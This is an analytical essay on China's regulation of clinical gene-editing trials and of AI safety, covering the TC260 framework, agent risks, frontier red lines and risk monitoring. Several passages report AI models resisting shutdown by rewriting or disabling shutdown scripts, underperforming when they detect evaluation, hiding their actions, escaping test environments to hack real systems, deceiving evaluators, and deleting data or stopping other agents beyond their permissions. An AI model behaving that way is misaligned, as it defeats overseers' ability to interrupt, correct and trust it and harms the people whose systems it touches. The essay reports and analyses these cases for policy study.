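The trial had exploited a gap that the government was already trying to close. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe six years in which China refined its rules for drugs while its rules for medical techniques lagged behind. Since 1 May 2026, the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), or Order 818, has governed new techniques that act on human cells or molecules. It also covers work on embryos that doctors then implant.

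Only top-class hospitals may run these trials. A scientific committee and an ethics committee must both approve the trial, and within five working days the hospital must file the plan, the laboratory and animal results, and proof of funding with the national health authority. The authority has experts evaluate the trial and must end it if they find major risks. After a severe reaction, the hospital must suspend the trial while its ethics committee decides whether it can continue. If a hospital tests a banned technique, the people responsible lose the right to do such research for ten years or for life, and the hospital pays at least a million yuan.

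Some of these rules might have saved the girl. Her parents had raised $860,000 for the therapy, and hospitals may no longer charge patients for taking part in a trial. National experts would also have received a report on the animal experiments. But the restriction on hospitals would have made no difference, because Xinhua Hospital was already in the top class. More seriously, the hospital files its plan after approving the trial, and Order 818 doesn't require it to wait for the experts' evaluation before treating anyone. Trials are therefore only monitored, while the later step, routine clinical use, needs a license. If a trial has a single patient, the experts could find a fatal flaw a month after that patient was treated.

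The order is also meant to speed medicine up. Sun Yat-sen University's *China’s New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* praises its "green lights", including priority review and a 20-working-day timetable for approving clinical use, which excludes the time the experts take. Haste and the pursuit of profit can reinforce each other. In April 2026 the National Health Commission proposed rules to close loopholes that let some institutions profit from experimental treatment, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026).

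Enforcement outside hospitals is harder. Order 818 forbids any organisation or individual to test a banned technique, but most of its penalties are designed for offenders with a medical licence or a research career to lose, and an unlicensed clinic has neither. The police can act under the criminal law, but someone has to tell them first. The order offers rewards for reporting violations and requires officials to keep informants' identities secret, which may help more than adding another layer of committees.

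### What was still missing

In *The M Case* (2026), Renzong Qiu, a Chinese bioethicist who shares the lead researcher's surname, thinks the hospital's ethics committee acted as a rubber stamp. He argues that the hospital and university essentially failed to implement existing regulations, and suspects that other institutions are hiding similar cases. He wants the National Health Commission to review every trial of an emerging biomedical technology. He also wants to bar medical scientists from owning companies in their field and to require prompt reporting of trial findings to regulators and the public.

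Order 818 requires the health authority to publish the names of each trial's sponsor and hospital, but does not explicitly require publication of a patient's death. In May 2019, Qiu and three colleagues called in *Nature* for a national register of such trials and for monitoring of gene-editing centres and fertility clinics. The filing system, which resembles their register, came seven years later.

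His strictest proposal is less convincing. He argues that it is unethical to test new therapies that carry a risk of death or severe, irreversible harm. This absolute rule would prevent many early trials in patients who are already dying. A month before the girl's treatment, doctors in Philadelphia gave a base-editing therapy to KJ Muldoon, a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disorder, and it worked. The Shanghai trial was much harder to justify because the girl's condition was not lethal. An ethics committee needs to compare the worst outcome of the treatment with the worst outcome of the disease.

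### Reading the silence

No further births of edited babies in China have come to light since 2019. The prison sentence and the new offence may have deterred people, especially university scientists with careers to protect. But the 2003 rules also seemed to work for fifteen years, and for most of that time they were untested because nobody had a practical way to edit an embryo.

Concealment is also plausible. If n clinics had each secretly produced an edited child, and each case independently had a probability d of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

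(1 − d)ⁿ.

If there were five secret cases, each with a 20 percent chance of exposure, the chance that none would be exposed is 33 percent. The true chance of exposure, d, is unknown, but the Shanghai death stayed out of the news for nearly sixteen months even though a hospital, a health authority and two angry parents knew about it. The parents of a healthy edited child would have much less reason to talk.

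Demand for edited children may also be low. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. The couples in He Jiankui's experiment also gained access to fertility treatment that the rules denied them, so their consent is weak evidence of wider demand. Demand could grow as the technique improves. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported new research on editing human embryos at the single-cell stage and scientists' worry that others would go further.

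Inspections could help separate these explanations. The National Health Commission counts 645 assisted reproduction institutions in China. If inspectors audited 65 of them at random, checking embryo records against laboratory purchases, and found no violations, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 30 of the 645 were breaking the rules. This assumes that inspectors would recognise any violation they saw, and it excludes unlicensed clinics.

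## AI in Chinese state policy

In a January 2019 speech, Xi asked for faster legislation on both gene editing and AI. Within about two years, the legislature had made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. Nearly eight years after the speech, China still has no general law on AI. Officials have described the worst case for AI in speeches, guidance and technical standards, while most of the binding rules concern the content that AI services produce.

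### From an ethics committee to Xi's speech

Chinese policy language on human control of AI predates today's chatbots. In September 2021, a committee under the science ministry issued ethical norms stating that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. The same clause gave people the right to decline an AI service, so it covered everyday use as well as disasters. Chinese diplomats repeated the wording on human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

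In July 2026 Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI. He told the conference that the authorities should pay close attention both to risks intrinsic to AI and to risks that derive from it. He also said that AI should "always remain under human control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He repeated this demand in Washington that September.

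Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asks whose control Xi means. An engineer would take "control" to mean a stop button, while a Party official might take it to mean the Party's command over information. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since it means both safety and security.

The force of worst-case language also depends on the kind of policy it appears in. Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts the country's policies into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Worst-case language appears almost entirely in the less binding layers.

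| Text | Force | Provision on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms for AI (2021) | Guidance | People can stop a system at any time |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | None |
| Basic safety requirements for generative AI (2024) | Standard | Providers should watch for long-term risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024–2026) | Guidance | Prevent loss of control |
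| Revised Cybersecurity Law (in force 2026) | Binding | No specific duties for AI developers |
| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance from three agencies | Developers should be able to block an agent and recover |
| Xi in Shanghai (July 2026) | Speech | AI remains under human control |
| Essay in *Qiushi* (November 2026) | Party commentary | AI could threaten human survival |

### Three versions of one framework

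The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed of these texts. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, has published a new version every September since 2024. TC260 works under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and drafted the latest version with specialist bodies, research institutes and companies, according to the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly editions as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy.

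The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026) that regulators can use it as a standard for assessing companies. He also expected companies that follow it to gain their customers' trust.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
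| Main addition | Risks inherent in AI and risks from its use | Derivative risks to society, such as lost jobs | Separate sections on agents and robots |
| Loss of control | A future possibility | A future possibility, now with its own principle | Reported cases, as well as a future possibility |
| Grading of risks | No separate grading principles | Grading principles added | By setting, level of intelligence and scale |

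In its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 did not rule out a future loss of control, in which an AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In version 2.0, it added a sudden leap in intelligence to the start of this sequence, and a governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, attributes most of the changes to a finer classification of risks and the new grading principles in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

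By September 2026, TC260 had examples of unexpected autonomous behaviour by AI models, which it described in a box in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Some models kept working after being told to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt a model and to trust its test results.

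These examples weaken a common argument for delay, that nobody has seen the danger, but they don't show that the rest of the sequence will follow. A model that disables a script to finish its task may have no aim beyond the task, and TC260 describes the behaviour as a way of completing a goal. Whether the model has a further aim makes little difference to the person trying to stop it, but it matters more afterwards, because engineers would correct a badly specified task differently from a tendency to seek power.

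The preface to version 3.0 also has a new warning about self-improvement. TC260 writes that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate its own progress as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive improvement, each version helps to build a better one, which is then better at building the next. If the first generation took nine months and each later one took two-thirds as long as the one before, the first three would take nine, six and four months, and all later generations together would take another eight. Research also has to wait for chips and experiments, so progress may not accelerate this way. But if it did, a regulator who reviews the rules once a year, as TC260 does, could miss most of it. TC260 asks only that people pay attention and be vigilant about whether the speed and direction of AI will exceed human foresight and control.

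### What the framework calls a bottom line

TC260 uses the word 底线, "bottom line", in two of the five principles that open version 3.0. In the first, it tells officials to tolerate AI research and give new uses room for trial and error, for example in supervised "sandboxes". It also tells them to hold the safety bottom line strictly and to act promptly against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The principle thus applies the same line and the same response to harms as different as a leaked address, which infringes someone's rights, and human extinction.

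The fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, is more specific and identifies agents that escape control as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to build a solid bottom line and keep AI under human control at all times. Xi gave the Politburo nearly the same list of measures in 2025. Like Xi's general formula, the principle includes preparation as well as prevention.

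Neither principle sets a numerical threshold. TC260 could still turn human control into a testable limit by breaking it into measurable parts. A tester could run a thousand trials in which a model is told to stop, and record how often it stopped, how long it took, and whether it tampered with the shutdown script. The tester would also have to specify the model's permissions, since a model that can't edit the script can't disable it.

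Version 3.0 contains some firmer limits. The interviewer in the fuller transcript on 华侨网 (2026) said that the framework draws red lines for people who download and use open-source models by listing prohibited acts. These limits bind users rather than the model's developer. They may not be enough because, as TC260 acknowledges, users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and no one can repair every copy. In the decision table used earlier for product releases, releasing an open-weight model is a full release with no recall. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found version 2.0's measures on open models weak, although concern about abuse of these models was growing.

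### Grading a model that has no users

In Appendix 1 of version 3.0, TC260 wants officials to grade each system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and then to match the safeguards to the grade. This is sensible for most products. A weak model that runs a power station may need more supervision than a more capable one that writes poems, and a fault in an app with 300 million users does more harm than the same fault in one with few users.

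The approach works less well for a model still in the laboratory. Suppose an assessor rates an unreleased frontier model 1 for setting, 5 for intelligence and 1 for scale, and a popular shopping assistant 3, 3 and 4. If the assessor averages the scores, the laboratory model gets 2.3 and the shopping assistant 3.3, so inspectors would examine the shopping assistant. If the assessor uses only the highest score, they would examine the laboratory model, which has a 5 against the shopping assistant's 4. Bottom-line thinking favours using the highest score, because one sufficiently dangerous feature can cause a catastrophe even if the others look harmless.

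GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* attributes a more exact threshold to TC260, with a separate tier for advanced systems trained with about 10²⁶ calculations. But the dimensions in TC260's grading principle are setting, intelligence and scale, not computing power. A computing threshold would be easier to audit than "intelligence", but it would not cover a smaller model that developers had trained more efficiently.

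### Agents and their permissions

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and they get the most new attention in version 3.0. The agent risk management framework in Appendix 2 takes up nine pages, more than the other two appendices together. In the main text, TC260 identifies four places where an agent can go wrong:

- Identity and permissions: someone steals the agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
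- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands its task, drifts from it, or follows a goal that an attacker has planted.
- Tools: the agent relies on a tool that returns false data or hidden instructions.
- Memory: the agent stores something false, or an attacker reads what it has stored.

A mishap at Tsinghua University involved the first two. Xu Ke, a professor there, told a conference that a student had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and deleted all the data. In the China Youth Daily report *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, 李 (2026) presents the case as evidence that an agent can cross a boundary despite isolation. A clearer instruction might have prevented this, but running the agent on a machine without access to the student's files would have protected them even if the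 agent misunderstood.

Another speaker at the conference proposed four limits under the heading of holding the safety bottom line. AI may plan but not rewrite its final goals, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, use resources but not acquire more by itself, and call on tools but not widen its own permissions. The last two are the easiest to enforce, since an administrator can log every new permission and every rented server. The first is the hardest, because a log doesn't show a model's final goals. The rule on self-improvement falls in between, because people can require a human signature but must first decide which changes need one. Wei Tao, the head of technical security at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, pointed out that agents work mainly through natural language, which is too ambiguous to define a boundary precisely. The same ambiguity affects the bottom lines that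 officials write in words.

In May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued guidance on AI agents, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The full title includes "innovative development" as well as standardised use, and two of the three agencies are also responsible for spreading AI through the economy.

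An industry guide published that June comes closer to a standard an inspector could apply. Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, led the work. The guide divides assistants into five levels by how well they can withstand attack, from basic compliance to resistance against sophisticated, persistent attackers. An assistant that moves money must have a person check the transaction, and one that gives medical advice may not replace a doctor. Assessors are to read documents, check settings and try to break in.

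TC260 is planning eight more standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the plan deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The plan also provides for limits on autonomy and ways to intervene, which would matter in a larger accident too.

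### Numbers for content but not for escape

China's rules on AI-generated content are much more specific. The 2023 interim measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate material that incites people to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

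TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024) turned these duties into tests. A provider must sample at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of questions drawn from a separate bank of those it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything. The document only advises providers to watch closely for long-term dangers, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to make malware or biological or chemical weapons.

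Part of the reason is technical. A score of 90 percent permits 100 bad answers in 1,000, which a censor can tolerate because moderators can delete them. Preventing loss of control requires a far lower failure rate. If an agent stays within its limits in 1,000 test runs, testers can conclude only that it escapes in fewer than about 3 tasks per 1,000, by the rule of three. A company that runs 100,000 tasks a day could still have up to 300 escapes a day. To support a limit of one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without an escape. Even those runs would prove little if the agent behaved differently when it recognised a test, as TC260 reports that some models do.

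A state benchmark had categories for an AI's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported results only for hallucination, the habit of making things up. According to the newsletter ChinAI, all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that also addresses hallucinations, along with data leaks. These defects are real and easier to measure than a wish for power, but officials could already have published the results for the other categories, however rough, so the omission also reflects their priorities.

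Officials acknowledge some of the gaps. Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's technical centre said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests to find poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check the guardrails themselves. Li Yangchun, from another official research institute, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators recheck a sample. Whether this works will depend on who pays the third parties and what they are allowed to publish.

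A 2025 article in the journal *China Soft Science* (中国软科学) proposes turning bottom-line prevention of AI risk into safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and redundancy, which correspond to the maxim's floor, worst case and preparation. Version 3.0 already describes many scenarios. Thresholds for loss of control would be the larger change, because an official who publishes one can later be publicly shown to be wrong.

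### Whose survival comes first

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued in a commentary on the regulator's website that version 2.0 of the framework had moved from preventing particular risks to keeping AI under human control. He said it guarded the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports a similar view from Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor, who said the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival.

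These are experts' interpretations, though the regulator published Wang's. They matter because they apply the Party's vocabulary to a danger that isn't specific to China or its government. But Wang also puts survival alongside national security and social stability, and the state has large bureaucracies working on the latter two.

Chen Yixin, who in 2019 explained Xi's four mechanisms for managing risk, is now the minister of state security. In a September 2026 essay, he set out six categories of AI risk. Lee points out that Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing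 AI down.

TC260's list of AI's inherent safety risks also includes the use of export controls by unnamed countries to cut off chips and software. In 2019, the government had also grouped protection from a technology's dangers with protection from lacking the technology. A chip shortage may delay a Chinese laboratory, but it would hardly make the laboratory's models harder to control.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further than the framework. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not binding,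 but it makes the subject safer for officials and scientists to discuss, which matters because fear of saying the wrong thing delayed the response to the outbreak in Wuhan by weeks.

Some official advisers rank the danger lower. In a report summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI might escape control but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That may be a reasonable way to allocate a budget by expected value, but it is not bottom-line thinking, so these advisers seem to put the maxim aside when they set priorities.

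### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Chinese commentators drew different lessons from the incident. In *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), 青州广电 retold it from a United Nations panel's briefing, stressed that the agents had deceived their evaluators and tried to cover up cheating, and asked how countries could work together to keep AI within bounds.

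Others could use the break-in to promote Chinese technology. Hugging Face said GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had been more useful for investigating it than more restricted American models. This fits Chinese developers' argument that defenders need models they can inspect and modify. In August, however, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British test environment, so the problem wasn't confined to American companies.

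The incident did not persuade the Chinese government to support a slowdown. When American AI executives called for one that September, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, since a pause would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead, but it could still reduce the risk.

### Emergency plans and a missing law

China has begun to plan for AI emergencies. A revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, covers AI safety. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published a guide to emergency response. The newsletter AI Safety in China covered both the guide and the revision of the Cybersecurity Law, which added no binding duties for AI developers.

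If an AI agent misbehaves on one company's servers, the company can cut the power, as long as someone has the authority to do so at any hour. A model that thousands of people have downloaded can't be shut down centrally, so an emergency plan would have to rely on protecting possible targets, such as banks and water systems, and restoring them quickly. In both cases, the first report will probably come from a company engineer, who needs the protection from blame that doctors in Wuhan lacked.

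Progress towards a general AI law has been slow. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan replaced it with broader wording about legislation for healthy AI development. Chinese experts have also circulated their own drafts. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into legislation. On 3 November the economic planning agency said that the country would accelerate AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. Until such a law passes, TC260 can recommend that developers be able to stop their agents, but developers that ignore the recommendation may not be breaking any rule.

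### Does China take the danger seriously?

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, argued that an AI disaster was more likely in China because Beijing had been careless about technological risk, was determined to lead in AI, and handled crises badly. They drew a parallel with the Cold War, when the worst nuclear accident happened in the Soviet Union.

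In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, responded to Americans who say there is no point in being careful if China isn't. Tse cited Xi's warning to the Politburo, the national emergency plan, compulsory safety assessments before public release, and a campaign in which regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market. China had also issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

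The record of Chinese disasters partly supports Drexel and Kelley. Officials in Tianjin didn't enforce the limits they had, and a Shanghai hospital approved a dangerous gene-editing trial on weak evidence. The nuclear programme is a counterexample, because China halted approvals within days of the Fukushima accident and later raised sea walls. Chinese officials seem to do better when they have a list of known hazards, independent engineers and a disaster abroad to learn from. AI incidents have now occurred abroad, but engineers don't yet have agreed tests for loss of control. A poor national record also doesn't show that a particular laboratory is careless, and an American company has had to disclose that its AI agents broke into another company's systems.

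Tse's evidence shows that the Chinese state can make AI companies obey. One example is the removal of 3,500 products, but that campaign dealt with violations such as unregistered services and harmful content. There would be better evidence of concern about catastrophe if regulators had held back a model because of its abilities. Concordia AI's own monitoring also complicates the optimistic case. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tracks, but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

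American specialists tend to place China between these positions. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that Beijing had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but had not made up its mind about it. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* gives reasons for distrust, including China's history of deception in arms control and its choice of diplomats rather than technical experts to lead its delegation to the only official AI talks of 2024. It also accepts that Beijing has grown more attentive as the technology has advanced. After the September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel would be useful even to governments that doubt each other's motives, provided each side reports its own accidents promptly.

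Lee thinks Americans mostly argue about safety against speed, while the Chinese state weighs control against speed. In this account, Chinese developers worry less about a future threshold for dangerous capabilities than about politically sensitive answers that could ruin their business next month. Lee works for an American group that promotes competition with China, but China's tests for content are exact and its advice on long-term risk is vague, which supports the account.

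In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and ultimate aim of its work. Officials can do both as long as safer products also sell better. When the two goals conflict, a floor rule would put safety first. Wen, the law professor, prefers a "dynamic balance" with no fixed point, in which safeguards tighten as risk rises and loosen as it falls. This suits ordinary products, but it lets officials trade safety for growth unless they rule out some outcomes entirely.

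Officials also have much clearer instructions about growth. The State Council's "AI+" plan calls for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Local governments add their own incentives to build computing centres and show that people are using AI. Provincial leaders once had targets for both growth and workplace deaths, and they changed their behaviour, and sometimes altered the figures they reported, to meet them. For AI, they have a target for adoption but none for loss of control, so an official who delays a risky agent can expect to fall behind on the target that superiors check.

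## Red lines for the most capable AI models

Chinese officials have not published a threshold for loss of control. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy, proposed thresholds in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. They issued version 2.0 a year later. The framework's red lines are unacceptable outcomes, such as a model that makes it much easier to spread dangerous pathogens. Its yellow lines are early warnings. When a model reaches one, the developer is supposed to test it more closely and strengthen its safeguards.

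*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already proposed yellow lines as an addition to the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic. The "law" is the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a chart of one against the other. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing. The paper also called for a scientific consensus on where the lines should be, which researchers still haven't reached.

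A yellow line only helps if it is far enough below the red one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, new models gain 5 points a month, the developer tests every four months, and new safeguards take two months to install. If a model scores just below the yellow line on one test, six months could pass before the safeguards prompted by the next test are in place. Models could gain 30 points in that time, so the yellow line should be no higher than 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers' safety frameworks vary in how often they require tests, how large a buffer they leave, and whether they call for deleting a dangerous model or only pausing work on it.

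The case for drawing red lines early is that a company that has spent a fortune training a model will be tempted to find its risks acceptable. If the company has already said which result would stop the release, it can't release the model despite that result without publicly breaking its word. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, leading Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines in a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself.

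### From a scenario to a zone

To decide where to draw a line, the laboratory and Concordia first describe how the harm could happen. They look at the deployment environment (where the model runs and who supervises it), the threat source (who or what would set off the harm, which may be the model itself) and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do). How much each factor matters can depend on the others. For example, a model that writes working attack code is less dangerous on an isolated computer in a bank than on a public website.

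The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need different treatment. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted the rules for them. Concordia wrote this companion guide with Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.

| Zone | Model in general | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
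| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted users, or use only through the developer's servers |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspend release; if the weights are already public, rely on defences elsewhere |

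Biological weapons are an example of how the steps work together. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the framework's red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". In one scenario, someone with bad intentions and some training runs experiments that keep failing. An expert could spot the mistake in the laboratory procedure, and a model might too.

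Shanghai AI Lab (2025) based the tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* on that scenario. They measured whether models could find errors in biological procedures, how much hazardous knowledge the models had, and how often they refused to share it. The lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed threat modelling before drawing a firmer conclusion.

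When a model's risk is uncertain in this way, bottom-line thinking suggests treating the model as yellow until someone shows that it is green. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

By November 2026 there was better evidence about at least one Chinese model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model beat human baselines on some biological tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences. These results do not prove that the model could guide someone all the way to a weapon, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice, but a yellow line is meant to give warning before such proof exists.

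The yellow-zone response is to strengthen safeguards, and Concordia measured how much this could help. Adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps changing the prompt until it works, cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which are filters around the model, improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biological risks. A company running the model on its own servers should therefore keep the guardrails on. Someone who downloads the weights can leave them off, so an open release gives up this protection, including against biological risks.

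### The laboratory's first results

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found none in the red zone. It finished testing on 10 July 2025.

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
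| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

These results are now mainly useful as a baseline. The cyber result in particular is out of date because Chinese open-weight models have become far better at hacking. The laboratory noticed that newly released models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. In February 2026 it made its hacking tests harder by adding 17 scenarios, according to version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It also tested a system that finds and repairs software flaws automatically.

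Anyone could download 13 of the 18 models before the test results came in. The framework requires controlled deployment for models in the yellow zone, but no developer could control a model that was already on thousands of computers. The results could still guide the next release.

### Concordia's monitor

Test results go out of date quickly, so Concordia built a platform to repeat the tests. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which introduced the platform's first report, covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

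The platform's risk index combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves. A simplified version would multiply a model's dangerous capability by the share of cases in which its safeguards fail. With invented numbers, if capability rises from 40 to 60 while the failure rate falls from 50 to 30 percent, the index drops from 20 to 18. If capability rises by the same amount but the failure rate stays at 50 percent, the index rises to 30.

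Both patterns appear in Concordia AI's early 2026 report of progress on misuse but not on loss of control. Misuse is probably easier for developers to fix, because they can train a model to refuse requests for help making nerve gas without making it worse at anything customers want. But the persistence that leads an agent to work around a shutdown may also help it finish long programming jobs, which customers pay for.

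Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. An index can rise that much without the danger multiplying. If an index counts only ability above a threshold of 40, for example, a model that improves from 42 to 48 quadruples its score, from 2 to 8, although its ability has risen by only 14 percent. That improvement could still be important, because the extra ability may be what an attacker lacked.

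The report had no automatic consequences, because Concordia is an independent organisation with no power to stop a release and the framework is voluntary. Two days after the report, Z.AI said it would delay releasing the weights of its new model because of the model's hacking skills. In September, Concordia's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about the combination of AI and biology. In October, it reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was curbing offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. These steps fit what the framework recommends, but Z.AI acted on what it knew about its own model, and the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that Concordia's index influenced anyone.

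### Models that disable the off switch

In recent tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them, according to Concordia AI. The model showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, so this behavior was unlikely to lead to a serious loss of control.

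A second group, Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a smaller related model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

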